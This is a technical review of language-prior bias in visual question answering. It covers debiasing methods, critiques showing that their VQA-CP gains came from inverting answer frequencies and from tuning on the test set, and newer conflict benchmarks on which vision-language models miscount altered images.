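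On VQA-CP v2, UpDn scored 39.18% without these methods, 39.93% with the simple product, 48.69% with Learned-Mixin and 52.05% with Learned-Mixin plus the penalty. The simple product has the clearest justification in probability theory but gained less than a point. Clark and colleagues warned that they had used the test set to choose the strength of the penalty in the best-scoring version.

They concluded from the results, along with gains on text tasks, that knowing a bias in advance is enough to train a more robust model. A sequel, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020), removed the need to specify the bias by letting a smaller model pick up whatever simple patterns it could.

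### Subtracting the question's direct effect

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Counterfactual VQA* that discarding the question-only branch at test time removes useful context, such as the fact that "What color" calls for a color, along with the unwanted link between bananas and yellow. Their method, CF-VQA, keeps the branch and subtracts its contribution when the model answers.

The method treats the question as affecting the answer in two ways: directly, and through the knowledge k that the model extracts from the question and image together. Let Z(q, v, k) be the score of an answer given the question q, the image v and that knowledge, and let an asterisk mark something that the model does not receive. Then:

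total effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)

direct effect of the question = Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)

total effect − direct effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*)

An ordinary model gives the answer with the highest Z(q, v, k), whereas CF-VQA gives the one with the largest difference in the last line. Contrastive decoding, a later technique for vision-language models, uses a similar subtraction.

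To compute the scores, Niu and colleagues trained three branches, for the question, the image and the two together. Their best version adds the outputs and takes the logarithm of the sigmoid:

Z = ln σ(Z_q + Z_v + Z_k)

A constant c, the same for every answer, replaces a missing input. Training sets c so that the predictions with and without the image are about equally sharp.

Suppose the banana is green. The question branch gives yellow a score of 3 and green 0, the joint branch gives yellow 0 and green 2, and the image branch and c are zero. The full scores are ln σ(3) = −0.049 for yellow and ln σ(2) = −0.127 for green, so an ordinary model would answer "yellow". With the question alone, the scores are −0.049 for yellow and −0.693 for green. Subtracting these from the full scores leaves 0 for yellow and 0.566 for green, so CF-VQA answers "green".

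The same arithmetic can go wrong on a yellow banana. Suppose the joint branch gives yellow 2 and green 0.2. The subtraction leaves 0.042 for yellow and 0.095 for green, so the answer is "green" even though both the question and the joint branch favor yellow. This happens because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high scores, so the score of an answer that the question already favors can rise only slightly. Training may adjust the branches to avoid such cases, but the formula itself favors answers that are rare in training.

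CF-VQA scored 53.55% on VQA-CP v2 with UpDn and 55.05% with the architecture designed for RUBi. Adding CF-VQA's subtraction of the question's direct effect to RUBi raised RUBi's score from 47.11% to 54.69%. Niu and colleagues showed that RUBi and Learned-Mixin are special cases of the same framework, but subtract a different effect. They concluded that a model can learn from biased data and still make unbiased predictions if it removes the question's direct effect at the end.

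That reading depends on each branch learning the effect that the causal diagram assigns to it. But the joint branch also receives the question, and the formula doesn't prevent it from learning part of the prior. The score also depends heavily on what replaces missing inputs. When Niu and colleagues replaced the uniform constant with the frequencies of answers in the training set, the score fell from 55.05% to 38.06%, slightly below that of the same architecture with no debiasing.

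### Training on the regions that people marked

Two other methods use information about which parts of the image matter, in addition to the questions, images and answers used by the methods above. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used maps from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. The maps covered about 6% of the VQA data.

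Training a model's attention weights to match human attention maps did not improve accuracy on VQA-CP v2. Selvaraju and colleagues got 39.37% with this method, compared with 39.49% for plain UpDn. A model can attend to the right region and still ignore it in later layers. To check how well attention reflected the model's decisions, they masked regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 with a gradient-based measure.

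Their method, HINT, therefore trains the gradients. It has three steps:

1. For each detected region, compute a human importance score, E_in / (E_in + E_out), where E_in and E_out are the average values of the human map inside and outside the region.
2. Compute the region's importance to the network, α, by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that represent the region. A large α means that small changes in the region would change the score a lot.
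3. Find every pair of regions that the two measures rank in opposite orders, and add the difference between their α values to the loss.

The full loss is

L = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ × L_VQA

where the sum runs over the misranked pairs, r and r′, and the second term keeps the model answering questions correctly. Because α depends on every layer between the region and the answer, the correction reaches the layers that attention training leaves alone.

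HINT raised UpDn's score to 46.73% on VQA-CP v2 and, slightly, from 62.85% to 63.38% on VQA v2. In a model trained on VQA v2, the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones rose from −0.09 to 0.18. Selvaraju and colleagues described the resulting model as "right for the right reasons", although a correlation of 0.18 leaves most of the human ranking unexplained.

Wu and Mooney (2019) noted in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* that HINT examines only the correct answer, but a wrong answer can draw support from the same region. When they asked UpDn what a man was eating, it answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, while focusing on the banana in his hand. The explanation for the correct answer, "banana", also pointed to the banana, so checking it alone would not have exposed the mistake.

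Their method, SCR, begins with a set of six objects that probably matter to the question. It measures the sensitivity S(a, v_i) of each answer a to each object v_i, again using gradients. An influence loss then requires at least one of the six to matter as much to the correct answer as any object outside the set:

L_infl = min over i in the set of: Σ max(S(a_correct, v_j) − S(a_correct, v_i), 0)

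The sum runs over all objects j outside the set. The object that gives the minimum is v\*, the most influential one. SCR then takes up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one and penalizes their sensitivity to v\*:

L_crit = Σ w(a) × (S(a, v\*) − S(a_correct, v\*))

The weight w(a) is small for answers close in meaning to the correct one, so the method barely penalizes "cattle" when the answer is "cow". In the example, the loss makes the banana count less toward "hot dog" and more toward "banana".

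Wu and Mooney reported 49.45% on VQA-CP v2 when they chose the objects from people's written explanations, and 49.17% when they used the human attention maps. The influence loss alone reached 47.8%. They also counted how often the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to v\* than the correct answer. With the written explanations, this fell from 35.5% to 19.6% of test questions. They took this as evidence that criticizing wrong answers helps a model generalize to different answer patterns.

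One of their comparisons casts doubt on whether human guidance was responsible for the gain. When they dropped the human annotations and chose objects by matching nouns in the question and answer, the score was still 48.47%, even though the objects chosen this way included only 54% to 57% of those chosen with human help. Either rough guidance works almost as well as careful guidance, or something else in the training produced much of the gain.

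### Which questions the gains came from

Niu and colleagues collected these methods' scores with UpDn, broken down by answer type. Their figures for Learned-Mixin differ from the original ones by less than 0.1 points.

| Method, with UpDn | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% | 63.48% |
| Adversarial regularization | 41.17% | 65.49% | 15.48% | 35.48% | 62.75% |
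| RUBi | 44.23% | 67.05% | 17.48% | 39.61% | not given |
| HINT | 46.73% | 67.27% | 10.61% | 45.88% | 63.38% |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.78% | 72.78% | 14.61% | 45.58% | 63.26% |
| SCR, written explanations | 49.45% | 72.36% | 10.93% | 48.02% | 62.2% |
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | 52.01% | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% | 56.35% |
| CF-VQA | 53.55% | 91.15% | 13.03% | 44.97% | 63.54% |

Every method gained at least 23 points on yes/no questions. On the "other" questions, which cover topics such as colors, sports and objects, the best gain was two points, and adversarial regularization lost more than ten. Better use of the image should have helped with these questions too. Only the entropy penalty gained much on number questions, and it lost about seven points on VQA v2.

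Yes/no questions are also where a model can most easily improve without using the image. Plain UpDn scores 42.27%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so a model could gain almost eight points by dropping its prior and guessing at random. CF-VQA scores 91.15% on these questions but 82.51% on the yes/no questions of VQA v2, where the training answers are a good guide to the test answers. It is hard to see why better use of images would make a model more accurate when its training data are misleading, and later work found that many of the gains on VQA-CP did not come from using the image.

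## How debiasing methods scored well without using the image

A program can score above 80% on the yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2 without images by favoring whichever answer was less common in training. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. They argued that many debiasing methods had gained accuracy in a similar way, whether or not their designers intended it, and blamed three faults in how researchers used the benchmark.

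### Three faults in one example

The first fault is that methods exploit VQA-CP's split of questions, which makes answer frequencies in the test roughly the inverse of those in training. Suppose 80% of the training answers to "Is there a" questions are "no", and 80% of the test answers are "yes". A program that samples answers from the training frequencies will answer "no" 80% of the time and be right on the test with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

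The program could instead sample answers in proportion to their inverse frequencies. The reciprocals are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for "no" and 1/0.2 = 5 for "yes", which rescale to 20% and 80%. Still without an image, the program would then be right with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%, more than double its previous accuracy.

| How the program answers | Ordinary test, 80% "no" | VQA-CP-style test, 80% "yes" | Retrained and tested on balanced data |
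|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the training frequencies | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| Gives both answers equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Samples from the inverse frequencies | 32% | 68% | 50% |
| Always gives the rarer training answer | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The second fault is tuning on the test set. VQA-CP has no validation set, so nearly all researchers used the test questions to choose their settings or decide when to stop training. In the example, each step down the table raises the score on the VQA-CP-style test. Tuning on that test will therefore move a method toward inversion, even if the method has no explicit instruction to invert.

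The third fault is that researchers retrained the model on VQA v2 before checking that their methods still worked on ordinary questions, which hid the damage. The paired images in that dataset make "yes" and "no" about equally common, so inverting their frequencies changes almost nothing. All four programs score 50% in the last column, although two of them do badly on ordinary questions when they keep their original training.

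### Guessing against the published methods

Teney and colleagues implemented the inverted guesser. For each of 65 question types, it samples an answer with probability proportional to the reciprocal of that answer's count in the training data. It leaves out the rarest answers because their reciprocals would be very large. They also tested another crude method, which takes an ordinary trained UpDn model and discards its top-ranked answer.

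They set aside 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions to measure ordinary accuracy without retraining. The table gives the results and those of a third method, the random-image regularizer, at two strengths.

| Method | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 37.62% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% | 31.98% |
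| Inverted random guesses | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| UpDn | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 59.93% |
| UpDn, top answer discarded | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 31.84% |
| UpDn, random images, weight 5 | 59.28% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 59.22% |
| UpDn, random images, weight 12 | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 57.24% |

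The inverted guesser beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It got almost nothing right on the "other" questions, which have too many plausible answers for a random draw to succeed. Discarding UpDn's top-scoring answer nearly doubled its accuracy on yes/no questions and raised its overall test score, but cut its accuracy on the held-out questions by more than half.

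These baselines show that large gains on yes/no questions, like those of the published methods, are not evidence of better vision, though they do not prove that any particular method worked by inversion.

### A score that rises while the model gets worse

The random-image regularizer resembles the published methods more closely. It trains the model on each question twice, once with the right image and once with an image from another question. For the mismatched image, it adds λ times the probability of the correct answer to the loss, where λ is a weight. The idea is that a model should not be confident of the right answer without a relevant image.

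When the image is random, the model can rely only on the question. If "no" is right 80% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.8 × P(no) + 0.2 × P(yes), which is smallest when the model always answers "yes". The penalty therefore rewards the opposite of the prior instead of only removing it. A model that has trouble telling a matching image from a random one may then favor "yes" on real questions too.

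Raising the weight λ increased accuracy on the VQA-CP test but reduced it on the held-out training questions. At λ = 12, the model had gained 16.6 points on the test and lost 10.5 on the held-out questions. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, showed a loss of only 2.7 points.

Teney and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their goal. VQA-CP accuracy was a fairly good measure of reliance on priors as long as researchers applied it to models built for other purposes. Those models weren't designed to invert the training frequencies, so relying less on the prior was one of the few ways they could score well. Once researchers made a higher score their goal, they counted any change that raised it as progress, and inverting the frequencies was easier than improving how models used the image.

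Raising the regularizer's weight from 5 to 12 increases the overall test score by 4.2 points, but it lowers accuracy on "other" questions by 1.8 points and on the held-out questions by 5.0. A researcher who picks the weight with the best overall score will therefore pick the worse model, even without intending to cheat.

In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) studied the method that trains a question encoder against a question-only adversary. On the first version of VQA-CP, the method raised yes/no accuracy by 35.06 points and lowered accuracy on "other" questions by 15.74 points. Accuracy rose from 16.75% to 93.41% on "Is there a" questions, while it fell from 47.71% to 21.36% on "What color is the" questions. Accuracy on held-out training questions dropped by 18.85 points.

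The adversary also made training unstable because its reversed gradients interfered with the main model's learning. On VQA-CP v2, the method scored lower than the unmodified model until Grand and Belinkov delayed the adversary for 2,000 training steps and phased it in over the next 4,000. With that schedule, it reached 42.33% accuracy, compared with 38.80% for the unmodified model.

Their examples of errors suggest that the question encoder no longer reliably recognized what kind of answer a question called for. When asked what animal was in a picture, the regularized model answered "beach". In another case, a parrot's bright orange color drew the model away from the part of the image that the question was about. These models were in a sense more sensitive to images, but they had become worse at working out what to look for.

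Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who introduced the adversarial method, had reported losses of only one to four points on ordinary data. Grand and Belinkov could not fully explain the discrepancy but thought implementation details might be responsible, so the size of the side effects may depend on the setup.

### Training on the wrong regions works just as well

HINT and SCR looked less vulnerable to this criticism because they train a model to respond to the image regions that people consider relevant. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the choice of regions mattered. They trained models using both methods with human importance scores, with those scores reversed so that irrelevant regions ranked highest, and with random scores. The random scores stayed fixed in one version and changed with each pass through the data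 in another.

| Regions emphasized in training | HINT on VQA-CP v2 | SCR on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Every version beat plain UpDn, which scored 40.1%, by eight or nine points. The differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. HINT with human cues agreed with its irrelevant and random versions on about 90% to 92% of test questions, but with plain UpDn on only 83.6%.

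Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training worked by making the model forget its priors. After HINT's training, UpDn's accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. In VQA-CP v2, "no" is the more common training answer and "yes" the more common test answer, so any disturbance that weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" improves its test accuracy. HINT's gain came almost entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. On "other" questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

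If forgetting is enough, a method that uses no regions should work too. They designed a penalty that pushes the score of every answer toward zero, including the correct one:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ × BCE(P, 0)

Here P is the model's list of answer scores, A the correct scores, 0 a list of zeros, and BCE the binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. The second term, the penalty, contains no information about the image, the question or the answer. The model scored 48.9%, between HINT and SCR, when the penalty was applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, and 48.2% when it was applied to all of them.

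A model that fitted this loss perfectly would not change its answers. With λ equal to 1, the optimal score for each answer is half what it would otherwise be, so the ranking stays the same. The gain presumably arose during a short period of extra training, before the scores settled. That fits the forgetting explanation and makes it even harder to attribute the gain to vision. Researchers have since had a similar dispute over decoding methods for current models.

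Teney and colleagues raised another possible explanation, that extra training on the questions with human-marked regions leaked information about the test set, whichever regions it emphasized. Only some of the training questions had marked regions, and the answers to those questions happened to be distributed more like the test set's. Nobody had measured this effect, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty did as well without being limited to the marked questions.

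To check grounding directly, Shrestha and colleagues took each question that a model answered correctly and found the image region to which the answer's score was most sensitive. They counted the answer as improperly grounded if that region was not among the three that people had ranked as most relevant. By this measure, 70.24% of HINT's correct answers and 80.22% of SCR's were improperly grounded.

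The measure is strict, since it considers a single region and a model may combine evidence from several. The versions trained on human cues had lower percentages than those trained on irrelevant or random ones, so human guidance apparently did improve grounding a little, but with no visible effect on accuracy.

### Gains that survive the criticism

Teney and colleagues found that, at moderate weights, their random-image regularizer helped slightly on "other" questions, where inversion is of little use. When they trained and tested on those questions alone, a weight of 4 raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered accuracy on the held-out questions from 59.14% to 56.89%. They read the pattern as a sign of real generalization, although held-out accuracy fell slightly more than test accuracy rose.

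Two methods from Teney's earlier work provide better evidence because they improved accuracy on both the test and held-out training questions. Gradient supervision, which learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers, raised accuracy on "other" questions from 43.33% to 44.70% on the test and from 54.74% to 56.10% on the held-out questions. The gains are small, but a method that only inverted the training frequencies could not have produced both.

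Reich and Schultz (2024) later replied, in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, that HINT, SCR and related methods had never been tested fairly. The models work from the output of an object detector, which often misses or mislabels the relevant object. If a question is about a cow that the detector has mislabeled, training the model to rely on that region teaches it to connect the wrong content with the right answer.

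They measured the problem on GQA, whose annotations identify the objects each question depends on. The detected objects contained all the necessary information for only 30% of the training questions. The usual method of choosing relevant objects, by how much their outlines overlap the annotated ones, worsened the problem. It selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 had the right content.

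Reich and Schultz corrected the training data by inserting missing objects and fixing wrong labels, and they selected relevant objects by content as well as position. They did not correct the test features. The table shows accuracy on an out-of-distribution split of GQA, for only the test questions where the detector had found everything needed. AttAlign trains attention weights to match the human cues, and VisFIS combines several grounding objectives.

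| Method, with UpDn | Original training features | Corrected features and cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92% | 62.54% |
| HINT | 54.83% | 64.17% |
| SCR | 56.13% | 64.34% |
| AttAlign | 55.25% | 66.17% |
| VisFIS | 57.60% | 68.84% |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the features, which added 6.6 points without any grounding method. But the grounding methods also worked better with good features than with bad ones. Compared with plain UpDn, HINT went from losing 1.1 points to gaining 1.6, and VisFIS's gain rose from 1.7 to 6.3. AttAlign, a type of training that had seemed useless in earlier work, gained 3.6.

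This result is compatible with the experiments on random regions, because the published gains on VQA-CP came from uncorrected features and forgetting can still explain them. Reich and Schultz show that the underlying idea can work when the relevant content is present, but their evidence comes mainly from GQA's generated questions. The same corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose questions were written by people.

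### Better practice, and tests that enforce it

For continued use of VQA-CP, Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both the test set and questions held out from the training set, analyzing only the "other" questions, and tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method. A regularizer's effect should grow with its weight, and small gains should be averaged over several random seeds. For future benchmarks, they ask for several kinds and degrees of shift, results on more than one scale, and pairs of examples that differ in only one way.

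At about the same time, *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, a benchmark whose design avoids two of the faults. It keeps GQA's training set unchanged and compares accuracy on common and rare answers. The researchers sorted test questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the objects on a wall, and kept the groups in which some answers were more common than others. An answer counts as rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group.

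Suppose a group has 100 questions about the color of roses, and the answers are 70 red, 20 white and 10 pink. The average is 33.3 questions per answer, and the cutoff is 1.2 times that, or 40, so white and pink count as rare. A model that inverts the frequencies can't do well on both common and rare answers. The benchmark also has a validation set with the same kind of shift, so researchers don't need to tune on the test set.

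UpDn scored 49.1% on common answers and 42.1% on rare ones. Kervadec and colleagues then added RUBi and two versions of the method that trains a model alongside a bias-only model. All three are meant to keep a model from learning which answers are common. They lowered accuracy on common answers, as one might expect, but they also lowered it on rare answers, to between 30.8% and 35.7%.

They also trained a model on GQA's annotated objects instead of detected ones, which effectively gave it perfect visual input. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that models rely on common answers partly because their visual evidence is poor, as Bayes' rule would predict. It also supports the argument that the features are missing content.

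Models can also learn shortcuts that combine the question with the image. In VQA v2, when a question contains the words "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" about 98% of the time. A model that learns this rule uses the image, but it will fail when someone asks what sport people are playing on the field in the background. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène et al., 2021) searched the training set for similar rules linking a few words and detected objects to an answer. It found about 1.12 million, about 90% of which combined words with objects.

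Their test, VQA-CE, consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. UpDn's accuracy was 63.52% on the whole validation set and 33.91% on these counterexamples. Some of that drop would occur in any model, because the selection removes many easy questions, so the comparison between methods is more informative. Dancette and colleagues trained seven debiasing methods on ordinary VQA v2 data, and none changed accuracy on the counterexamples by more than two points.

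*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS, a benchmark with nine out-of-distribution tests. Each collects answers that are rare given a different clue, such as the question type, a keyword, an object in the image or a combination of these. All nine tests share one training set. Under the benchmark's rules, researchers choose settings on ordinary validation data, on the grounds that nobody knows in advance how the real world will differ from the training set.

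The next table shows how many points each method gained or lost on each of the four benchmarks, relative to the same model without the method. The SSL method adds a second training task to balance the data.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD, rare answers | VQA-CE, counterexamples | VQA-VS, average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.49 | −6.4 | −1.66 | −3.92 |
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | +12.31 | −9.9 | +0.35 | −0.95 |
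| Random-image regularizer | +15.63 | not tested | +0.50 | not tested |
| SSL | +16.02 | not tested | not tested | −1.18 |

The comparison is rough. RUBi's VQA-VS figure comes from a different base model, and Kervadec and colleagues ran Learned-Mixin without its entropy penalty because it did better on GQA that way. Even so, none of the large gains on VQA-CP carried over. Si and colleagues also measured the effect of using test data to select a model. SSL beat UpDn by 0.24 points when they chose the model on the out-of-distribution test questions, but trailed by 1.18 points when they chose it on ordinary validation data.

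A correct rare answer does not guarantee grounding either. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether models relied on the relevant objects when they answered correctly. About 67% of UpDn's correct answers were badly grounded on ordinary GQA questions, compared with 64% on GQA-OOD questions with rare answers.

They therefore built GQA-AUG, a test that is difficult to pass without relying on the right object. For a question whose answer is "cat", for example, they changed the cat's entry in the list of detected objects so that the answer became "dog" or "bird", and kept the question the same. UpDn scored 16.27% on the altered items. After training on corrected features, it scored 64.36%, and nearly all of its correct answers were well grounded.

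The two models scored 40.09% and 41.67% on the unaltered versions of those questions, so ordinary accuracy barely reflected a very large difference in grounding. The correction did not change the answer frequencies in training, so inversion can't explain the gain. The test is somewhat artificial because it edits word-based descriptions of objects rather than photographs.

### Moving to another dataset

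All of these tests rearrange or alter existing data. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) used a test closer to ordinary use, training a model on one dataset and testing it on others. The models were ViLBERT and ALBEF, both already trained on millions of captioned images. There were four datasets: VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz, which contains questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs.

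Accuracy was lower in every case than for a model trained on the test's own dataset. The smallest drop was 5.3 points, and the largest drops were on VizWiz. Pretraining on captioned images usually helped but did not eliminate the drop. The best version of ALBEF scored 49.6% on VQA-CP and 72.1% on VQA v2.

Language priors account for only part of these losses. A classifier that chooses from the common answers in VQA v2 could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz, even with perfect vision, because its list lacks the other correct answers. Scoring by exact match also rejects good answers, such as "table" where the annotator wrote "on table". When people judged the answers instead, accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets narrowed but did not disappear.

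Some of the remaining errors came from the form of the questions. GQA questions usually ask "What animal" is in a picture, whereas Visual Genome has questions such as "Who is holding the Frisbee?" ViLBERT's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "dog" fell by 47 points between the two datasets. Other errors came from the prior overriding the image. After training on Visual Genome, the model sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing to protect his head, although his head was bare.

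## What current models do when an image contradicts expectation

Researchers could weaken the priors of the 2020 classifiers by rebalancing one dataset, but that does not remove the priors a vision-language model learns from text. As Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, language models learn visual facts from text alone, such as that the US flag has 50 stars. If developers removed every question about chickens from the visual training data, the model would still be biased toward answering that a chicken has two legs.

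Researchers therefore change the image instead of the training data. They write conflict items, which are questions paired with an image that contradicts the answer the wording suggests.

### Familiar objects with one detail changed

Vo and colleagues altered images of well-known things and asked models to count the altered part. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, added stripes or circles to logos, and changed one element in each flag, chessboard or other game board. They also included optical illusions, half of them altered to make the famous answer wrong, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

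Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) first identified unaltered subjects and counted their parts without error. On the test images, which showed altered subjects, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered versions. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5 and Grok-4 to the evaluation.

| Subject | Average of the first five models | GPT-5 |
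|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 4.76% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 14.95% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 25.83% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 84.72% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 18.15% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 48.48% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 18.15% |
| Average | 17.05% | 30.72% |

The illusions raise the averages because they are yes/no questions, which a guess answers correctly half the time. Without them, the first five models averaged 11.4%. Chess pieces account for about 60% of GPT-5's improvement, and it was still almost always wrong on animals. Grok-4 averaged 17.71%, no better than the older models. Both newer models have identical scores for game boards and grids, which may be a copying error.

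Some of these failures probably come from poor vision. The first five models scored 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. Poor vision doesn't explain the failures on animals. People counted the legs almost perfectly after two seconds, and Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by listing the coordinates of each object, scored 74.36%.

### Newer models and the usual count

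In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They generated 554 pairs of images, each with one ordinary picture and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most counts small so that counting would be easy.

The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although these figures come from majority votes among 25 people, which hide individual mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B did better on the altered images, at 64.6% and 62.1%.

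On altered images, 77% of the models' errors were the usual count. Each question had four options, so random errors would have matched the usual count about a third of the time. Models gave the usual count for roughly two-thirds of the images with a missing part, but for only 22% to 36% of those with extra parts.

Weak counting could still explain some of the errors, although Alzahrani and colleagues argue that they would be more evenly spread if models simply couldn't count. The usual number is a sensible guess for a model that can't count the parts reliably. Accuracy also fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. These scores are for models with extended reasoning turned off. Turning it on for four models raised their average accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points.

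### A prior that the picture itself triggers

Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the subject's name in each question with a general word, so that "parrot" became "animal". Accuracy hardly changed. This complicates the idea of a language prior, because the words "How many legs does this animal have?" don't favor two over four. The model must recognize the parrot in the picture before it can recall that parrots have two legs.

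They conclude that the knowledge must come from the vision side, but a model could recognize the parrot by sight and still have learned the number of legs from text. The result shows only that the prior can be triggered without naming the subject.

Making the subject harder to recognize reduces the effect. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues removed or replaced the backgrounds of their images, which raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. Some of that gain may have come from making the parts easier to see, because they cropped the animal pictures to the legs. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 points.

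Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested models with prompts that draw attention to the prior before asking the question. Their PriVE-Bench covers missing parts, counts, fashion, common objects and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. On the altered images, both models gave the answer that matched the prior about 51% of the time and another wrong or unclear answer only about 2% of the time. The leading prompts probably make these error rates higher than they would be in ordinary use.

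### What the earlier conflict tests left uncertain

Three earlier benchmarks established this kind of test for vision-language models. HallusionBench (2024) pairs easy and hard items and includes 181 images altered by hand. VLind-Bench (2025) contains 2,576 images generated with DALL-E and uses four stages in sequence to decide which answers count toward the language-prior score. ViLP (2025) contains 600 generated images that are unusual, and its prompts include added text that favors the usual answer. The best scores that Vo and colleagues list for these benchmarks range from 31.4% to 89.4%, so results depend heavily on how the items are built.

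Ma and colleagues object that all three assume every model has the same priors. When they compared six models, any two gave the same answer without the image less than 80% of the time. They also found that models could answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without the image, for three reasons:

- The model has no strong expectation and guesses correctly.
- The wording gives the answer away or is ambiguous. "What is unusual about the color of the rose?" hints that the rose isn't red.
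- The model already expects the supposedly surprising answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, expected dolphins to be pink.

The last objection is that most of the images show impossible things. A model may reject such an image as a mistake, which is different from misreading an unusual but possible scene.

### How ViSiP-Bench measures a model's own prior

Ma and colleagues designed ViSiP-Bench to address these problems. It has 4,500 questions about rare but real scenes, such as a square watermelon. They built it in four steps:

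1. Claude Opus 4.7 listed 200 common expectations in each of six areas: physical properties, time and space, science and math, customs and culture, psychology, and the functions of objects.
2. For each expectation, it described three real situations that violate it.
3. The researchers searched the web for photographs of these situations and used image generators when they couldn't find enough. The generated images include anime and oil-painting styles as well as realistic ones.
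4. Annotators wrote a neutral question with four options for each image, and two reviewers checked it independently.

Every model answers each question twice, once without the image and once with it. The prompt is the same both times and tells the model to guess if it cannot see an image. The answer given without the image, a_B, serves as that model's own prior. If a_V is the answer with the image and a\* is the right answer, the prior adherence rate (PAR) is

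PAR = (number of questions with a_B ≠ a\* and a_V = a_B) / (number of questions with a_B ≠ a\*)

Suppose a model answers ten questions without the image and gets one right. PAR excludes that question. If the model repeats its earlier answer on four of the other nine when it sees the image, its PAR is 4/9, or 44%.

PAR registers only changes in the final answer. For open models, Ma and colleagues also calculate visual information gain (VIG), which measures how far the image shifts the probability of the right answer. With p_B for that probability without the image and p_V for the probability with it,

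VIG = ln(p_V / (1 − p_V)) − ln(p_B / (1 − p_B))

A tiny constant in each fraction prevents division by zero. In the example of the boy who wrote 110 for a sum that comes to 114, a model might give 110 a probability of 2% without the picture and 40% with it. VIG is then −0.405 + 3.892, or 3.49, which means that the picture made the odds of 110 about 33 times as high. If 114 still has a probability of 55%, the model answers 114 anyway. VIG can therefore show when a model used the image but its prior prevailed. PAR cannot distinguish these cases from those in which the image had no effect.

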